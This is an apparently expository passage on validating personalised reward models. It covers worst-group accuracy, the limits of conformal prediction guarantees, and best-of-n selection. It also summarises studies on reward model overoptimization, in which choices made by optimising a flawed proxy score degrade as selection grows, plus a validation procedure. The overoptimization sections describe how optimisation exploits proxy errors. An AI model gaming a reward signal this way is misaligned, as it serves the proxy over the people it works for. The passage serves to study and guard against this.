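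*WILDS* scores a model by its accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, which means that nine in ten reviewers get better predictions. Each reviewer has at least 75 reviews in the test data, but if a model's true accuracy were 70% for everybody, chance alone would still put the tenth percentile at about 63% with 75 reviews each. *WILDS* also plots the reviewers' accuracies against the spread that chance would produce.

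With 20 pairs per person, chance has a much larger effect on measured accuracy. To account for this, a developer can split each person's test data in half, using the first half to find the worst-predicted tenth of users and the second to measure their accuracy again. Their accuracy will return to the average if the low scores were due to chance, but stay low if the model predicts these people poorly.

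Personal data can improve accuracy for the worst-served people as well as on average. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained two models on the Amazon reviews. One received only the review, and the other also received 20 of the reviewer's other reviews, without their star ratings. On 1,334 new reviewers, the second model was more accurate both on average and at the tenth percentile. However, a review usually reveals most of what its author thought, so this task is easier than predicting a choice someone hasn't made yet.

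### A 90% guarantee is an average

Conformal prediction is the best known of the methods that predict a range with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value. Suppose a developer fits a model that predicts ratings of answers, then takes one rating from each of 99 other people and records the size of each prediction error. The 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If it is 12 points, a predicted rating of 70 becomes a range from 58 to 82.

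A new person from the same population is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, from smallest to largest, so their error is within the margin at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. Statisticians call the chance that a range contains the right answer its coverage.

But this 90% is an average over people, so coverage could be 95% for nine users in ten and 45% for the rest. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose predicted ranges are right for 95% of patients overall but never for those under 25.

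A patient would rather have a guarantee for people exactly like them, but no useful method can offer one without assumptions about the population. If people's descriptions vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage for almost every description without such assumptions must produce ranges of infinite average length. Barber and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman.

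Suppose ratings run from 1 to 100, and a method must give each user a range that contains their rating at least 90% of the time, whatever the population. Take a new user whose exact description matches nobody in the data, and pick any rating, such as 3. In some possible population, people with almost exactly this description always give a 3, but a sample would almost certainly include none of them. The data therefore can't rule out that population, so the method has to include 3 in this user's range at least 90% of the time. The same argument applies to every other rating, so on average the range must cover at least 90% of the scale.

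Barber and colleagues then prove that a weaker guarantee hardly helps. Suppose the developer wants 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the population, including groups that nobody has named. A crude solution is to use ranges that cover 99.5% of everybody. Even if all the misses fell in one group of 5%, they would affect only a tenth of it. The theorem shows that no method can guarantee this coverage with ranges that are much narrower on average. If errors are normally distributed, the 99.5% ranges are about 1.7 times as wide as ordinary 90% ranges.

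A developer can provide guarantees for a few groups chosen in advance by calculating a separate margin for each, and one of those groups can be a single person. Nine of that person's own ratings are enough for a 90% range, with the largest of the nine errors as the margin, as long as the person's tastes and topics stay the same.

That guarantee is also an average, but over the sets of nine ratings the person might have supplied. About one set in 20 gives a margin that covers less than 72% of the person's future ratings. With 99 ratings and the 90th smallest error as the margin, that 72% rises to about 85%.

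### Picking the highest score

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model ranks typical pairs, but many systems use the model to pick one option from a long list. The top-scoring option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the model overrates it.

Suppose the true values of 100 hotels have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are independent with the same mean and standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 normally distributed values averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.5.

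*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for how much of the score is real value when values and errors are normally distributed. It is the partial-pooling formula again, with the score as the only answer and a population mean of zero. True values and errors have equal variances here, so half of the score is real on average, and the chosen hotel is worth about 1.8.

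| Options | Score of the chosen option | Its true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

This model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. Its choices keep improving as the list grows, although it overrates them by more and more.

A rare, large error can do much more damage. Suppose one hotel in 100 has an enormous lobby, and the model adds 10 points for this although the traveller doesn't care about lobbies. Accuracy on random pairs only falls from 75% to 74.5%. But a list of 100 hotels has a 63% chance of including at least one of these hotels, and one of them will then rank first. The average value of the chosen hotel falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. With a list of ten hotels it would be about 1.0, so the longer list leads to a worse choice here.

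Random test pairs rarely test how well a model ranks the highest-scoring options, because both options come from the top 1% of scores only once in 10,000 pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, argues that a reward model has to be reliable where optimisation will search.

### What experiments have found

Gao and colleagues made the early measurements. Human judgements were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of its preferences, used them to pick the best of n answers, and checked how the large model scored the winners. As n grew, the true score rose and then fell. It fitted the curve

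true score = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. If β were a quarter of α, that would be at about 150 answers. The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. With normally distributed errors the true score would never fall, so something else must have gone wrong too.

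Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Training on four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times didn't. One person will rarely supply 2,000 comparisons, although a personalised model that fits only a few weights per person should need far fewer.

In a larger version of this experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest true score that selection could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so each doubling of the data added less than the one before. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well. Here too, a reward model supplied the preferences.

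Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examine what kind of error makes longer lists harmful. They assume that true values have a maximum and that errors don't depend on the true values. If errors are normally distributed, the true value of the chosen option approaches the maximum as the list grows. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme errors more often, it levels off below the maximum. If extreme errors are even more common, the chosen option eventually becomes no better than a random one.

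They then tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers and 32 responses per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as likely to be correct as the average response. All six exceptions were in writing code. One model was most accurate when choosing between two programs and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing from 32. Three others, when choosing from 32, were 7.6 to 17.1 points less accurate than picking a program at random.

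Ordinary ranking accuracy identified the problem cases about as well as the study's own measure, which looks only at the top of the list. Poor held-out accuracy is therefore a reason to distrust a model. However, a model with 83% ranking accuracy still chose badly in one of the simulations, so good accuracy doesn't prove that a model is safe.

There is less evidence on personalised models. Ma and colleagues ranked six reward models by their scores on a benchmark the team had built, and by how well each picked the best of 16 answers for a user, as judged by a language model. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26. They describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor of performance in use, partly because it has about 1,000 pairs in each subject area, which is enough to measure each model's accuracy to within about three points. But with only six models, the correlation would have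 to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

### The selection-crisis study

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more accurate personalised reward model leads to better text. To guide a chatbot's writing, the system picks each token based on the sum of the reward model's score and the chatbot's estimate of how likely that token is.

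The study used three datasets. The models adapted to new users who weren't among the training users.

| Dataset | Training users (average pairs each) | New users (average pairs each) |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) |
| PRISM | 1,232 (22.1) | 139 (14.5) |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 (48.8) | 126 (49.2) |

The researchers first checked how often the combined score ranked a user's preferred text above the rejected one. On the Reddit data, Kendall's τ between the methods' ranking on this measure and their ranking on reward-model accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. A τ of 0.31 means the two rankings agree on about 65% of pairs of methods, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. With only about eight methods, τ has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so these results don't rule out a fairly strong relationship. On PRISM, no personalised reward model was as accurate as the pooled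 one, which reached 77.9%.

Pref-LaMP, built for this study, also tests the text the chatbot writes. The chatbot writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and the score, from 0 to 100, measures word overlap with the researcher's real title. The table shows results for a chatbot with seven billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy on preference pairs | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
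| Pooled reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| No reward model | – | 45.5 |
| No reward model, with the user's most relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The pooled model was 19 points more accurate than LoRE, but the titles produced with the two models were equally close to the real ones. The pooled model scored 99.9% of the titles as improved, so a developer who relied on its scores would have been badly misled. Putting examples in the prompt worked best for the two larger chatbots, but for the smallest one it was slightly worse than using no examples.

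Rezk and colleagues' results support only a narrower version of their conclusion that reward-model accuracy is broken as a way to select methods. Most of the reward models changed the overlap by only about half a point, so they had little effect on the titles and the experiment had little chance of separating good reward models from bad ones. The rejected title in each pair also came from another researcher's paper on a similar subject, so a pooled model could reach 85% accuracy by recognising which title fits the abstract, without learning anyone's taste.

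The method of guiding generation also matters, because these reward models learned from whole texts but had to score unfinished ones. The researchers didn't test whether a more accurate model is better at choosing among finished answers, because they considered that approach too slow for personalised text.

### A procedure for validating the model

1. Set the baselines before looking at the personalised model's results. These should include the profile-free baseline, a pooled model and the person's own earlier choices placed in a prompt, with test–retest consistency as a rough ceiling. An old, cheap method may be hard to beat. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, ran a three-year-old translation metric on a reward-model benchmark whose creators hadn't tried one. With only 550 million parameters, it scored 86% on hard translations into Chinese, compared with 80%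 for GPT-4o, although it did much worse on translations into English.

2. Split the data by intended use, keep related pairs together, and report accuracy for each person with an interval. The developer should use one part of the data to choose between versions of the model and open the final test set only once.

3. Test choices as well as rankings. The personalised and pooled models each pick their favourite from the full list, and the person compares the two picks without knowing which is which. If the person prefers the personalised model's pick in 15 of 20 independent comparisons, the interval starts at 53%, just enough to show a benefit. If the picks get worse as the list grows, the developer can shorten the list. In the six problem cases that Gui and colleagues found, a limit chosen on separate data raised accuracy by about nine points on average. Another option is to penalise uncertain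 scores, for example where several reward models disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that using several models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

4. Ask the person about uncertain cases. A prediction of 50% can mean that the person is indifferent or that the model has too little data, and only the second is worth a question. If the estimated score difference is zero with a variance of 4, one answer roughly halves the variance. If the variance is already 0.01, an answer changes almost nothing. Counterfactual pairs are useful here because they isolate one feature. The answers should go into the training data and not the test set, since questions chosen for their difficulty would make the model look worse than it is.

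5. Abstain where the interval is too wide. Suppose the model puts option A ahead of B by 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.6. The chance that the person prefers A could then be anywhere from 41% to 88%, so the system should show both options or ask. With a standard error of 0.3, the range is 55% to 80%, and recommending A is reasonable. The developer should report how often the model abstains for each person, because it could raise its average accuracy by refusing to predict for anyone unusual. The intervals themselves also need checking against new choices, since a persistent correlation can make an interval both narrow and wrong.
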